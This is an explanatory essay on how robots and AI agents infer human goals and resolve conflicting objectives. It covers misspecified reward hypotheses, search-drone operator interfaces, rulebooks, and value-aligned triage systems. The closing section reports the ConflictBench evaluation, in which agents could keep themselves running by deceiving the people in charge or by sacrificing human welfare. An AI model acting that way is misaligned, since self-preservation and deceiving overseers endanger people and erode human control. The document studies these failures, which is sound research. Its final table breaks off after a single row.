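The two approaches could work together. Driving to a fire door that leads to both goals is useful whichever goal is correct, so a robot could concentrate on such steps while its posterior is near 50% and give up options only as the evidence builds. The amount of evidence it should require would depend on what it was about to give up. It would need much less evidence to go left if the battery still allowed a return to the locker room than if it didn't.

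## When the agent lacks the terms in which the goal is stated

A robot can infer only objectives it can represent. The valve robot's reward covers the valve, the length of the leak and the loss of the robot. If the supervisor steers it round a wet patch because she is worried about contamination, no combination of weights on those three features describes what she wants. One combination will still fit her steering better than the others, and the robot will become more confident in it the more she steers.

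Suppose three patches of solvent lie on the way to the valve, and the supervisor takes the robot on a long detour round each one. The robot considers only two explanations, that she wants the valve closed quickly or that she wants to keep the robot safe. It gives each detour a probability of 0.02 if she is in a hurry and 0.06 if she is protecting the robot, because the detours happen to pass a little farther from a damaged ceiling. Each detour therefore triples the odds that she is protecting the robot. If the odds start even, they reach 27 to 1 after three detours, which is a probability of 96%. The robot will now keep away from damaged ceilings but still drive through solvent.

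Bayes' rule divides by the sum over all the candidates, so their posterior probabilities add up to 100% however badly they all fit. Even the better explanation gave the three detours a joint probability of only about 1 in 4,600, but the posterior does not show this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) calls a robot's hypothesis space, the set of objectives it considers, misspecified when what the person wants lies far outside it. Tracking uncertainty does not help in that case, because the robot only compares the hypotheses with each other and does not check whether any of them is correct.

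### Noticing that no candidate fits

Their remedy changes the role of β, the number that measures how reliably a person picks the better action. Most systems fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with the objective θ:

P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

When β is zero, the noisy-rational model predicts random choices, so the person's input is equally likely under every objective. If the best-fitting β is near zero for every objective, the person probably cares about something the robot cannot represent.

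In the plant, suppose the supervisor had ten routes to choose from at each patch. Someone choosing at random would take the detour with probability 0.1 each time. If the robot starts with equal probabilities on all four combinations below, three detours give:

| Explanation | Probability of three detours | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| In a hurry, chooses well | 0.000008 | 0.4% |
| Protecting the robot, chooses well | 0.000216 | 10% |
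| In a hurry, chooses at random | 0.001 | 45% |
| Protecting the robot, chooses at random | 0.001 | 45% |

The robot now gives "protecting the robot" a probability of 55% instead of 96%, and there is a 90% probability that neither goal explains her steering. Random choice stands in for every reason the robot has no feature for, so the 90% doesn't mean she is steering at random.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot with low confidence is working jointly with a person, it should stop and ask. If it is doing a task by itself and gets an occasional push, they say it may be better to ignore the push and carry on. Ignoring the push would be a poor choice in the plant, where the robot would return to its old route and cross the next patch.

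The full calculation is too slow for a robot that someone is pushing in real time, so they derived a shortcut:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the push the person gave, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ sets the penalty on effort. Suppose the only feature the robot knows is its height above a table. If the person pushes it straight down, u is close to u* and the estimate is high. If she pushes mostly sideways, most of her effort doesn't change the height, so u is much larger than u* and the estimate is low. The robot then changes its weights less when its features are less likely to explain the push.

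They tested the full method on demonstrations by twelve people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee. The robot's features included a laptop but not the participants' clothes. When people were protecting the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they were protecting their clothes, its confidence was low for every objective. In a further study, twelve people corrected the arm while it moved. If the robot lacked the relevant feature, it ended up closer to the desired behaviour with the shortcut than with a fixed β. If it had the feature, the two methods worked equally well. The robot never learned the missing preference, but with the shortcut it did less damage to the parts of the task it already had right.

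The method fails when a known feature happens to vary with the missing one. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they were protecting the laptop. The valve robot would make the same mistake if the detours fitted "protecting the robot" with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.06. Adding features makes such accidental fits more likely. Bobu and colleagues think only much more, and more varied, input can expose them.

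A robot can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a user who wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't control it well enough to avoid spilling three-quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes she could have shown it any movement will conclude that she wanted to spill the coffee. They prove that, in the worst case, overestimating a person's options makes a robot certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating them means it learns nothing. The proofs assume that people always choose their best available option, but underestimating still seems the safer error when a supervisor has a joystick and a poor radio link, because a robot that has learned nothing from her can still ask what she wants, which a robot certain of the wrong reward would have no reason to do.

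### Teaching a missing feature

The robot can infer from low confidence that it is missing a feature, but not which one. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues have the robot ask a person for "feature traces". The person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to a distance she is comfortable with. Each point on the trace should have a higher feature value than every later point, so a trace of 39 points, the average in their experiments, provides 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons.

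A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot adds the feature to the reward with a weight of zero, then uses the correction it could not explain to adjust the weight. Separating these steps is sensible because a robot learning from a full demonstration has to work out what matters and how much it matters at the same time. The resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those a network learned from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data points.

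Twelve people new to the method also taught usable features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. But they all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Feature traces would also be awkward in the plant, because a trace for "distance from solvent" has to start in the solvent.

Describing the feature in words avoids that problem. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after a spoken or written correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance to the laptop, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The model also writes the code that computes each new feature, and demonstrations then set the features' weights.

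Adding features is not always enough. In small grid worlds, a method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow and had to be broadened, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A feature can also be broadened too far. "Keep out of that" might refer to this patch of solvent, to any solvent or to any liquid, and a robot that chose the broadest meaning would also avoid the decontaminating foam.

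Corrections are hard to interpret partly because changing the robot's path alters many features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) has the person move an object while the path stays the same, so that only the object can explain the change. A supervisor could perhaps do this in a simulated copy of a damaged plant, since nobody can rearrange the plant itself.

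Sometimes the robot has the right feature but too little evidence about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person whose demonstrations carry a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. Their robot looks for a feature that varies unusually widely, names it in a plain sentence and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to choose which behaviours a person should compare. Both methods work only for features the robot already has.

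### RINAO: drawing features on a map

Much of what matters in a wilderness search is a place, which an operator can point to on a map. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) used this to build RINAO (Responsive Interface for iNtuitive Aircraft Operation), which turns an operator's sketches, phrases and marked points into a map of where a search drone should look.

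Their test scenario shows why nobody could list the features beforehand. A 23-year-old backpacker is overdue in the Colorado mountains. He recently went through a breakup and may be suicidal, so searchers should look closely at the cliffs. Unexpected snow and high winds hit the day before, so he may have sheltered somewhere protected from the west. Another team already has the northern valley, so the drone's operator takes the southern one, with orders to sweep quickly along the trails. Each of these facts changes which places are worth searching, and the operator learns most of them at the command post.

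RINAO divides the map into cells and gives each one a value:

r = θ·Φ + Δ·Ψ

Φ holds six fixed map features: roads, trails, buildings, water bodies, tree cover and flow lines (streams, gullies and other water channels). Each feature's value falls with distance as exp(−d / cell size), where d is the distance to the nearest feature of that type. With 100-metre cells, the trail feature is 1 on a trail, 0.37 at 100 metres and 0.05 at 300 metres.

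Ψ holds the features that the operator creates during the mission. She draws an outline with up to twenty corners, names it, and builds a phrase from "Go" or "Don't Go", a relation such as "inside", "near" or "north", and the name. "Go north of the neighborhood" adds one feature, which gives each cell the probability that the label "north" fits it. The probabilities come from a softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the change from north to northeast is gradual.

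The program has to infer the weights θ and Δ. Its evidence is a set of points that the operator marks as places to visit or avoid. The probability that she marks a cell for a visit rises with the cell's value:

P(visit | r) = α σ(r) + (1 − α)(1 − σ(r)), where σ(r) = eʳ / (1 + eʳ)

The logistic function σ turns any value into a probability. The accuracy parameter α is 0.9, which allows a 10% chance that a mark means the opposite of what it appears to mean.

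Suppose the weight on trails is 2 and the weight on "inside the southern valley" is 1.5. A cell that is 100 metres from a trail and has a 95% probability of counting as inside the valley is worth 2 × 0.37 + 1.5 × 0.95, or about 2.2. The operator would mark it for a visit with probability 0.82, compared with 0.90 if the program assumed she never made mistakes. The parameter that allows for mistakes matters much more for surprising marks. If a cell is worth −5, the probability of a visit mark is 0.11 with the parameter and 0.007 without it. Without the parameter, one accidental visit mark on such a cell would shift the weights a long way.

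An operator may mark only a few points, so the starting assumptions matter too. Each map feature starts with an expected weight of 0 and a lot of uncertainty. A sketched feature starts at 1.5, because an operator who draws something is probably interested in it. She can also label any feature a priority, which raises its starting weight to 6 and reduces the uncertainty around that weight. A new sketch therefore affects the search map before she marks any points.

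Combining these Gaussian (bell-curve) starting assumptions with the logistic function gives a posterior that has no simple formula. RINAO therefore uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the posterior's peak, the most probable set of weights, and fits a Gaussian around it. The sharper the peak, the narrower the Gaussian and the more certain the estimate of the weights. Each cell then has an estimated value and a variance. Doubling the number of features can make the calculation take up to eight times as long, but a laptop can still handle a few dozen features.

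When the operator presses "save", the program infers the weights from her current inputs alone. Ray and colleagues chose this because a mission can change suddenly, for instance when a ground team needs help with an area that is hard to reach, and the old weights could send the drone to the wrong place. The drawback is that the program does not build up information about its operator over time. They suggest that later versions could learn what a particular person means by "near" or "far".

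### How to measure agreement

Nobody can look up an operator's true weights, so researchers have to compare her objective with the machine's indirectly. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests. They wanted to find out how well people understand a robot's reward, but the same tests can show how well a robot has captured a person's:

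- Free response: the person writes down which features matter and how they rank.
- Feature selection: she chooses the features from a list and ranks them.
- Preference elicitation: she picks the better of two paths, several times over, and the score is the share of her choices that match the machine's.
- Best demonstration: she draws the best path she can. The score is that path's reward under the machine's objective, divided by the reward of the machine's own best path.

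In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested these measures in an experiment with people and found two underlying components: feature alignment, which is how similar the features and weights are, and policy alignment, which is how similar the resulting behaviour is. A robot can have one without the other. If the valve robot avoided liquids to protect its motors, it would behave as the supervisor wanted at the wet patch, but it would have no reason to avoid a dry powder that contaminated the building.

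For the two feature tests, the score is the number of features and pairwise rankings the person and machine share, divided by the number that appear on at least one of their lists. Suppose a person names trails and streams, with trails first, and the machine ranks trails, streams and woods in that order. They share two features and one ranking out of six items, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5.

This formula is harsh when the machine ranks more features than the person names. If the person names k features and the machine ranks n, including the same k in the same order, the score is k(k + 1) / (n(n + 1)). For six features and ten, the score is only 0.38, even though the two agree on everything the person mentioned.

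*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced a newer measure, which compares a person's ranking of whole trajectories with the reward function's. It needs no list of features, so it can be used even when the person and the machine describe the task in different terms.

### What happened when ten experts used RINAO

Ray and colleagues tested RINAO with ten public-safety experts, who had a median of 13.5 years' experience. Each expert used it to plan the search for the backpacker over about 38.5 km². The researchers compared RINAO with a 2004 inverse reinforcement learning method, which inferred weights from flight paths that the same experts drew.

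| Measure | RINAO | Baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features named freely | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Features ranked from a list | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Choices between paths | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Best path drawn | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Error in rating 21 places (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

Only the differences in freely named features and in place ratings are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in freely named features is too small to matter in practice.

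The scores are modest. The experts and the program agreed on 57% of the choices between paths, while tossing a coin would give about 50% if nobody ever answered "unsure". The low scores for freely named features partly reflect the harsh formula, and some experts misunderstood the question. One listed "footprints", which no map contains. The two feature scores may also be too generous, because they compare the sizes of the weights and ignore their signs. A program that sent the drone towards roads would match an expert who wanted to avoid them, as long as both gave roads the same importance.

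The place ratings are difficult to interpret, though they seem to be RINAO's best result. The error is the squared difference between the expert's rating and the program's, divided by the program's own variance. A program could therefore halve its error by doubling its variance, without improving any estimate. Ray and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from differences in how the two methods handle uncertainty.

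RINAO has a clearer advantage in speed. On an ordinary laptop, it inferred the weights in 1.74 seconds on average, compared with 13.97 seconds for the baseline. It also used 1.6% as much data, but this overstates the effort saved, because the baseline's data includes every point along each flight path, and a person can draw a whole path in one stroke. Still, at least one expert found it hard to settle on a single path, and marking places of interest seems closer to how searchers think.

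The baseline could also use the experts' sketches and phrases, so the comparison is between two ways of learning weights. It does not measure how much adding features improved agreement. Measuring that would require a version of RINAO with only the fixed map features.

The experts gave the system an average of 73 out of 100 on a standard usability survey, where 68 or more counts as above average. One said it "lets me be more of a searcher than a pilot". They used it in very different ways; for example, one marked six points and another marked 190. Seeing the program's map helped them notice features they had overlooked, and one expert revised the inputs 17 times. They gave their lowest ratings to their confidence in using it, understandably, since most had practised for less than an hour. Some were also confused that they could give the same instruction in several ways, such as "Go inside"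 the southern valley or "Don't Go inside" the northern one.

This evidence comes from one scenario and ten people, and no aircraft flew the plans. A real flight might run into problems that a map doesn't show, such as wind in a narrow valley or a patch of forest too dense for the camera.

The experts also named features that RINAO could not represent, most often "peaks" and "ridges". An operator can outline one ridge and tell the drone to go there, but the program learns only about that place. It cannot infer that she would want to search the next ridge too. Similarly, the safety officer could outline a patch of solvent and add "Don't Go inside" in a few seconds, but the robot would still drive through the next patch.

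Ray and colleagues plan to add elevation data, which should solve the problem for ridges. For features nobody has thought of yet, a language model like the one in FLEX might turn the operator's words into a new map layer. So far, though, its developers have tried FLEX only on small grids and tabletop tasks.

RINAO also cannot detect that a feature is missing. Its accuracy parameter covers both accidental marks and marks that depend on something the program cannot represent, and its value is fixed. If an operator marks one ridge after another and no map feature fits them, the program treats the marks as probable mistakes. If it instead inferred the parameter from her marks, as Bobu and colleagues do with β, it could warn her that its map features do not capture what she is looking for.

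## When goals conflict and no plan satisfies them all

Suppose the supervisor has made all her goals clear. She wants the robot to close the valve, find the missing worker and keep the solvent where it is, and the robot has a feature for each. But it has only one battery and a few minutes, and it cannot be at the valve and in the locker room at once. Further inference will not remove this conflict, because she wants both the valve closed and the worker found.

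### Kinds of conflict

Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) sort such conflicts by cause in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*. They use "constraint" to cover laws, orders, norms and goals.

| Conflict | Cause | Example in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability | The constraints contradict each other | One order keeps every fire door shut, another keeps the escape routes open |
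| Mutual exclusivity | The constraints are compatible, but no available action meets them all | There is time to reach the valve or the locker room, but not both |
| Uncertainty | The agent does not know enough about the situation or the outcome | The worker may have gone home |

Unsatisfiable constraints include those that appeal to values with no common unit of measurement. Constraints are usually mutually exclusive because there isn't enough time, space or some other resource to meet them all. They can also be mutually exclusive because meeting one makes another impossible, as when cutting the power to prevent sparks also locks the electric doors. One situation can contain several of these conflicts. The case of the missing worker, for example, involves both a shortage of time and uncertainty.

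Designers can often settle contradictions between rules beforehand, because they can find them by examining the rules. *ACoRe* (2023) describes a program that takes conflicts already identified in a specification and searches for changes that would remove them. One of its examples is a mine pump that should run when the water is high but stop when there is methane, so the goals conflict when there is high water and methane at the same time. One proposed repair stops the pump for methane only if the water is not high. An engineer still has to decide whether a flood is worse than the risk of an explosion, but has plenty of time to do so before the pump is in use.

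Reading the rules will not reveal that closing a valve conflicts with searching for a worker. The two are compatible in most accidents, and they conflict here only because of the layout of the building, the charge in the battery and the moment when the roll call came up short. With 20 constraints there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each might conflict in some situations but not in others. Jones and colleagues conclude that designers cannot foresee all these interactions, so the agent needs a way to handle new conflicts during the task. They propose five steps:

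1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on an existing policy.
2. Work out what type of conflict it is.
3. Look for information in the situation that might bear on it.
4. Propose courses of action, evaluate them and choose one.
5. Carry out the choice and check whether it resolves the conflict.

This is an outline based on early prototypes. Much of the difficulty is hidden in the third step, because almost anything might be relevant. Jones and colleagues think goal reasoning, in which an agent manages its own goals, would be a good starting point for building it.

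### Weighting and its limits

The usual way to evaluate plans is to score each one on every goal, weight the scores and add them up, as in the valve robot's reward and the mission software of the underground contest. Researchers still use this method in experiments with rescue robots. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) reports trials in which teams of four and eight marine vehicles went out to reach swimmers. Each team trained on 30,000 simulated missions, and the weighting between objectives stayed fixed throughout training and deployment.

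Weighting always produces an answer, and it lets a large gain on one goal make up for a small loss on another. But some reasonable plans can never win, whatever the weights. Suppose the robot has three plans, with w as the weight on the leak and 1 − w as the weight on the search:

| Plan | Leak | Search | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: go straight to the valve | 1 | 0 | w |
| B: search for the worker | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
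| C: close a nearer valve that stops part of the leak, and search the rooms on the way | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so plan A or plan B always has a higher weighted sum than plan C, even though neither is better than plan C on both goals. If plan C scored 0.55 on each goal, it would have the highest sum for any w between 0.45 and 0.55. In general, a plan cannot have the highest weighted sum if its scores fall below the straight line between those of two other plans.

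Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores measure. If they are chances of success, weighting is right to reject plan C, because the robot could toss a coin between A and B and have a 50% chance of achieving each goal, which is better than 45%. If the scores measure how much of each goal the robot achieves, part of both may be worth more than all of one. The designer can allow for this by taking the square root of each score before adding. With equal weights of 1, A and B then total 1 each and C totals 1.34. Ranking plans by their worst score also selects C.

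*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) develops a form of compromise for software whose features have conflicting requirements, such as one feature for landing safely and another for planning deliveries. The method temporarily relaxes one or both requirements, ideally by no more than necessary, instead of letting the higher-priority feature override the other. This suits requirements that a machine can partly meet. It would not help much if the worker were in one of two rooms and the robot had time for only one.

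### The sailor overboard

Jones and colleagues simulated a rescue at sea that exposes a different weakness. An agent commands a ship with urgent orders to return to base. When the ship is 20 nautical miles from port, the agent learns that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. Not counting the extra fuel needed for the search and rescue, the ship has enough to go back 10 miles and still reach port, so the agent can count on covering only the nearer half of the search area.

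Across 1,000 simulated scenarios, the researchers varied how close to its fuel limit the ship came before turning for home, and how much a rescue counted relative to a safe return. They then plotted successful rescues against successful returns. Turning back at 95% of the limit reduced the number of rescues, whatever the weights. At the other end, longer searches endangered more returns for few additional rescues. The best policy seemed to be at the bend between the two. It was also less sensitive to the exact weights, which is useful because nobody is likely to know them.

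But in some runs this policy turned the ship back after the ship had spotted the sailor. People generally treat rescue as a duty once they have seen the person in the water. The researchers therefore tried a rule that turns the ship back when its return is in danger, unless it has already found the sailor, in which case it completes the rescue first. This rule did nearly as well overall as the weighted policy.

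A fixed weight cannot represent the duty, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose another hour of searching has a 10% chance of saving the sailor and adds 20 percentage points to the risk of not reaching port. After a sighting, staying has a 30% chance of saving him and adds 60 points. Both choices add two points of risk for each point of rescue chance. The ship therefore stays in both cases if a rescue counts for more than twice as much as a safe return, and leaves in both if it counts for less, so no weight makes it give up the search but stay with a man in view.

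The designer could fix this by adding a feature for abandoning a sailor who is in sight and giving it a large penalty. The failure therefore lies more in the list of features than in the arithmetic, and to prevent it the designer must realise beforehand that a sighting matters.

One can also question whether the duty is justified, since a sailor nobody has spotted needs help just as badly. In the simulation, an agent gives up so little by respecting the duty that it may as well do so, but the question would be much harder if this regularly meant losing ships. Jones and colleagues did not study what people would choose in any of their scenarios. They relied on earlier research about the duty to rescue and on their own judgement of what people would likely expect, which seems safe for the sailor but less so when the options are more evenly balanced.

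### Four calls on one ship

In another of their simulations, pirates attack four merchant vessels at once, and the agent's ship can go to the aid of only one. An attack lasts up to 30 minutes and succeeds 95% of the time if nobody intervenes. The ship has a standing duty to stop each attack. It cannot choose which vessel to help by ranking its duties, because the same duty applies to all four.

The agent needs other information to tell the four vessels apart, such as their locations, the ransom the pirates could demand for each, and the chance of arriving in time. The researchers compared three strategies over 1,000 runs: go to the closest vessel, go to the one with the highest ransom, or go where the expected saving is greatest. Three invented vessels are enough to show how the strategies differ:

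| Vessel | Ransom | Chance that going there saves it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | $1 million | 60% | $0.6 million |
| Middle | $4 million | 30% | $1.2 million |
| Farthest | $5 million | 10% | $0.5 million |

On average, going to the closest vessel saves $0.6 million and going to the most valuable one saves $0.5 million. The third strategy, which picks the middle vessel, saves $1.2 million and also did best in the simulation. To use it, the agent has to reinterpret a duty as a quantity it can add up. That involves a value judgement, because counting ransom leaves out what might happen to the crews.

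The calculation depends on the accuracy of the agent's information. In one variation, a memo from command reports that smaller merchant vessels now carry water cannons and can defend themselves fairly well. An agent that kept using its old statistics sometimes protected ships that could have defended themselves and left others exposed. Jones and colleagues add that the agent should consider where its information comes from, since a random social media post deserves less trust than a memo from command.

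Sometimes the agent can find a plan that removes the conflict. In the paper's last scenario, the ship must stop a pirate attack but must also inspect an unidentified object that may drift away. The agent sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates and inspects the object later. If the valve robot has a loudspeaker, it could call out for the worker on its way to the valve. An agent should look for plans like these before it decides which goal to sacrifice.

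### Fixed priority orders

Many designers prefer to rank goals instead of weighting them, so that no amount of convenience can outweigh a life. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a ranking method they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly.

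Suppose a car cannot stop before it reaches an obstacle but could cross a double line to avoid it. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, so the car crosses. A rulebook can also rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions. In that case, if another vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

No outcome is forbidden outright, because sometimes every option is terrible and an autonomous car still has to choose one. The car therefore needs to measure how badly each outcome breaks a rule. For a rule against hitting people, the measure might be the kinetic energy transferred to them, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision at least slows down as much as possible.

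The order can also be partial, with some pairs of rules left unranked. In the valve robot's case, if neither the leak nor the search ranks above the other, plans A, B and C are all acceptable. A rulebook can permit the compromise that weighting always rejects, but it does not rank the compromise above the other two plans. If either goal ranks above the other, the compromise is no longer acceptable.

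Rulebooks handle the sailor case well because the designer can rank "do not abandon a sailor in sight" above returning to base, and "search for a sailor not yet seen" below it. They can also handle the four merchant vessels, because Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank by adding their scores with positive weights. If each score is the expected ransom for one vessel, minimising the total sends the ship where the expected saving is greatest.

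The main weakness of a strict order is that any gain on a higher goal, however small, outweighs any loss on a lower one. If finding the worker ranks above limiting contamination, the robot would spread solvent through the whole building to raise the chance of finding him by a tenth of a percentage point. The designer can reduce this problem by rounding the scores so that tiny differences count as ties.

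Someone also has to think of the rules in a rulebook. Jones and colleagues compared ten earlier approaches on seven kinds of knowledge that they think an agent needs for new conflicts. Rulebooks partly covered one of the seven, and none of the other nine approaches covered them all. This is a harsh test for rulebooks, because they are meant for writing priorities down beforehand.

Written priorities don't resolve every conflict between a ship's duties. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea mostly cover two vessels at a time. A ship that another vessel is overtaking must keep its course and speed, but it may also have to turn to starboard for a third vessel crossing its path. A code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to follow these rules. The rules put avoiding a collision first, but don't specify which of the other duties takes priority.

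In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026), regulators rank general concerns once, and a program then works out each vessel's priorities in each encounter. Duties of the same kind towards different vessels stay unranked. In seven simulated encounters with two to four vessels, the program certified that every broken rule in the final plans was unavoidable, either because a conflicting duty that was ranked higher, or not ranked against it, forced the violation, or because no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule.

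Lercher and colleagues also give a good reason to prefer priorities to weights. Changing one weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, while adding a priority can rule out acceptable outcomes but never makes a forbidden one acceptable. This makes it easier for a regulator to revise the rules safely.

Their results qualify the claim that designers cannot prepare for conflicts that depend on the situation. Designers don't have to foresee a particular encounter if its duties fall under concerns that someone has ranked. But a partial order can still leave several acceptable outcomes, and Lercher and colleagues assume that the law provides a further measure for choosing among them. The valve robot has no such measure, but it has a supervisor.

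### Letting the supervisor choose

A supervisor can settle a trade-off without assigning weights to the goals if the robot shows her the options. She first needs to see which goals conflict. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) describes staff-scheduling software that can show the user a small set of constraints that cannot all hold together and let her resolve one such conflict at a time. It can also propose a minimal set of constraints to correct so that the rest can all be satisfied, and she can accept all or part of the proposal. In a preliminary experiment, users needed only a few rounds to reach a workable schedule.

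In the plant, the robot might be working under four constraints: close the valve within ten minutes, search the locker room, avoid the solvent and keep enough battery to get out. Suppose it cannot meet the first three together, because the only route to both places that avoids the solvent takes sixteen minutes. The robot can then ask the supervisor about only those three constraints. She might let the gas leak for six more minutes.

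The robot can also learn about her goals from her choice. In the engineer's reward, each minute of leaking subtracts 2 points, so six more minutes subtract 12. If the search has a 10% chance of finding the worker, her choice implies that finding him is worth more than 12/0.1 = 120 points to her, which is more than the 100 for closing the valve. If she then refuses to search another room for six minutes with a 2% chance of finding him, finding him must be worth less than 12/0.02 = 600. The robot now has a range of 120 to 600 points for a value she might have found very hard to state.

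These figures hold only if she believes the chances on the screen. If she privately thinks he is 30% likely to be in the locker room, her first choice shows only that finding him is worth more than 40 points. The robot should therefore display its estimates and let her correct them.

The robot should also show her plans that would never rank first under its own formula. Suppose it offers A, B and C, and she chooses C, the compromise. Under the noisy-rational model with β at 10, someone who adds up weighted scores would choose C at most 23% of the time, whatever her weights. Someone who judges a plan by its worst score would choose it 98% of the time. If the robot first considered both ways of judging equally likely, it should now be at least 81% sure that she judges by the worst score. If it had shown only A and B, she would have had to choose one, and the robot would have learned a weight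 that misrepresents how she thinks.

### Whose trade-off?

Another safety officer might have chosen differently without being wrong. DARPA, which ran the underground contest, started a programme called In the Moment for such decisions. DARPA (2022) gave the example of two seasoned military leaders who face the same situation and make different tactical choices. The programme initially focused on triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. It tries to match an algorithm to a particular person's priorities, then tests whether people trust the matched algorithm more. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes this trust as willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

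Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes of decision-makers:

- Protocol focus: sticking to the rules even when an exception seems sensible.
- Fairness: treating patients alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions.
- Risk aversion: preferring predictable outcomes, even at some cost to the average result.
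- Continuing care: staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones.
- Moral desert: favouring patients who behaved well or did not cause their own injuries.
- Utilitarianism: trying to do the most good for the whole group.

To steer a language model, the researchers gave it a description of someone high or low in an attribute. They sampled five answers under each description, then added the votes for the side they wanted and subtracted the votes for the other. The best model, Llama 2 13B, went from matching the target about half the time to matching high targets 83% of the time and low targets 86%. The smaller Falcon 7B showed no clear improvement. These models are very old now, so the figures are mainly evidence that the approach can work.

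Steering a system towards a particular value can reverse its decision. In one scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt. The unsteered system treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. When steered towards moral desert, the principle that people should get what they deserve, it treats the other person first.

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) introduces a method that can combine several attributes. A language model scores each option on every attribute, and a simple formula picks the option whose scores are closest to a person's target values. This method can choose a compromise: if the target is (0.5, 0.5), an option at (0.45, 0.45) is 0.07 away, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each 0.71 away. But an option at (1, 1) is also 0.71 away, so it would lose to (0.45, 0.45) despite scoring higher on both attributes. That is reasonable for attributes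 that describe a style of deciding, but a mistake for goals such as stopping a leak, where more is always better.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured the priorities of 64 military medical staff on four attributes, such as favouring patients from their own unit or searching for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. The staff then saw decisions from several AI systems and chose which one to delegate to. They picked the system matched to their priorities over an unmatched baseline 85% of the time. This equals the programme's target for its second phase, which was up from 60%, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

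Ratings of trust also rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which would account for roughly 5% of the variation. So people clearly prefer a system that shares their priorities when they have to pick one, but their trust in it depends mostly on other things. In the UK, Dstl's March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, describes similar trials in October 2025, in which participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI, but it gives no results.

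People may willingly delegate to a system that makes bad decisions. A medic who favours his own unit may trust a system that does the same, though many patients would object to both. Someone other than the individual medic therefore has to decide which attributes a machine may copy.

The approach could still be useful at the plant. If the safety officer worked through hypothetical accidents during training, the robot could start with an estimate of her priorities instead of the manufacturer's. McVay and colleagues found that their assessments also predicted how participants behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, so answers given at a desk are at least somewhat informative about behaviour under pressure.

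### Language-model agents under pressure

A robot controlled by a language model might know which goal should take priority and still not act on it. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 150 simulated emergencies that unfold over several turns. In 51 of them, the agent could protect people only by sacrificing itself. In 47, its assigned task competed with human welfare for limited resources. In the other 52, it could keep itself running by deceiving the people in charge.

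They used two measures. One was whether the agent achieved the outcome that was better for people. The other was whether its reasoning and actions consistently put people first, even if it failed, as judged by GPT-5. The table gives the second measure for three of the models, which received video as well as text:

| Model | Self-sacrifice | Task against welfare | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 81% | 62% |
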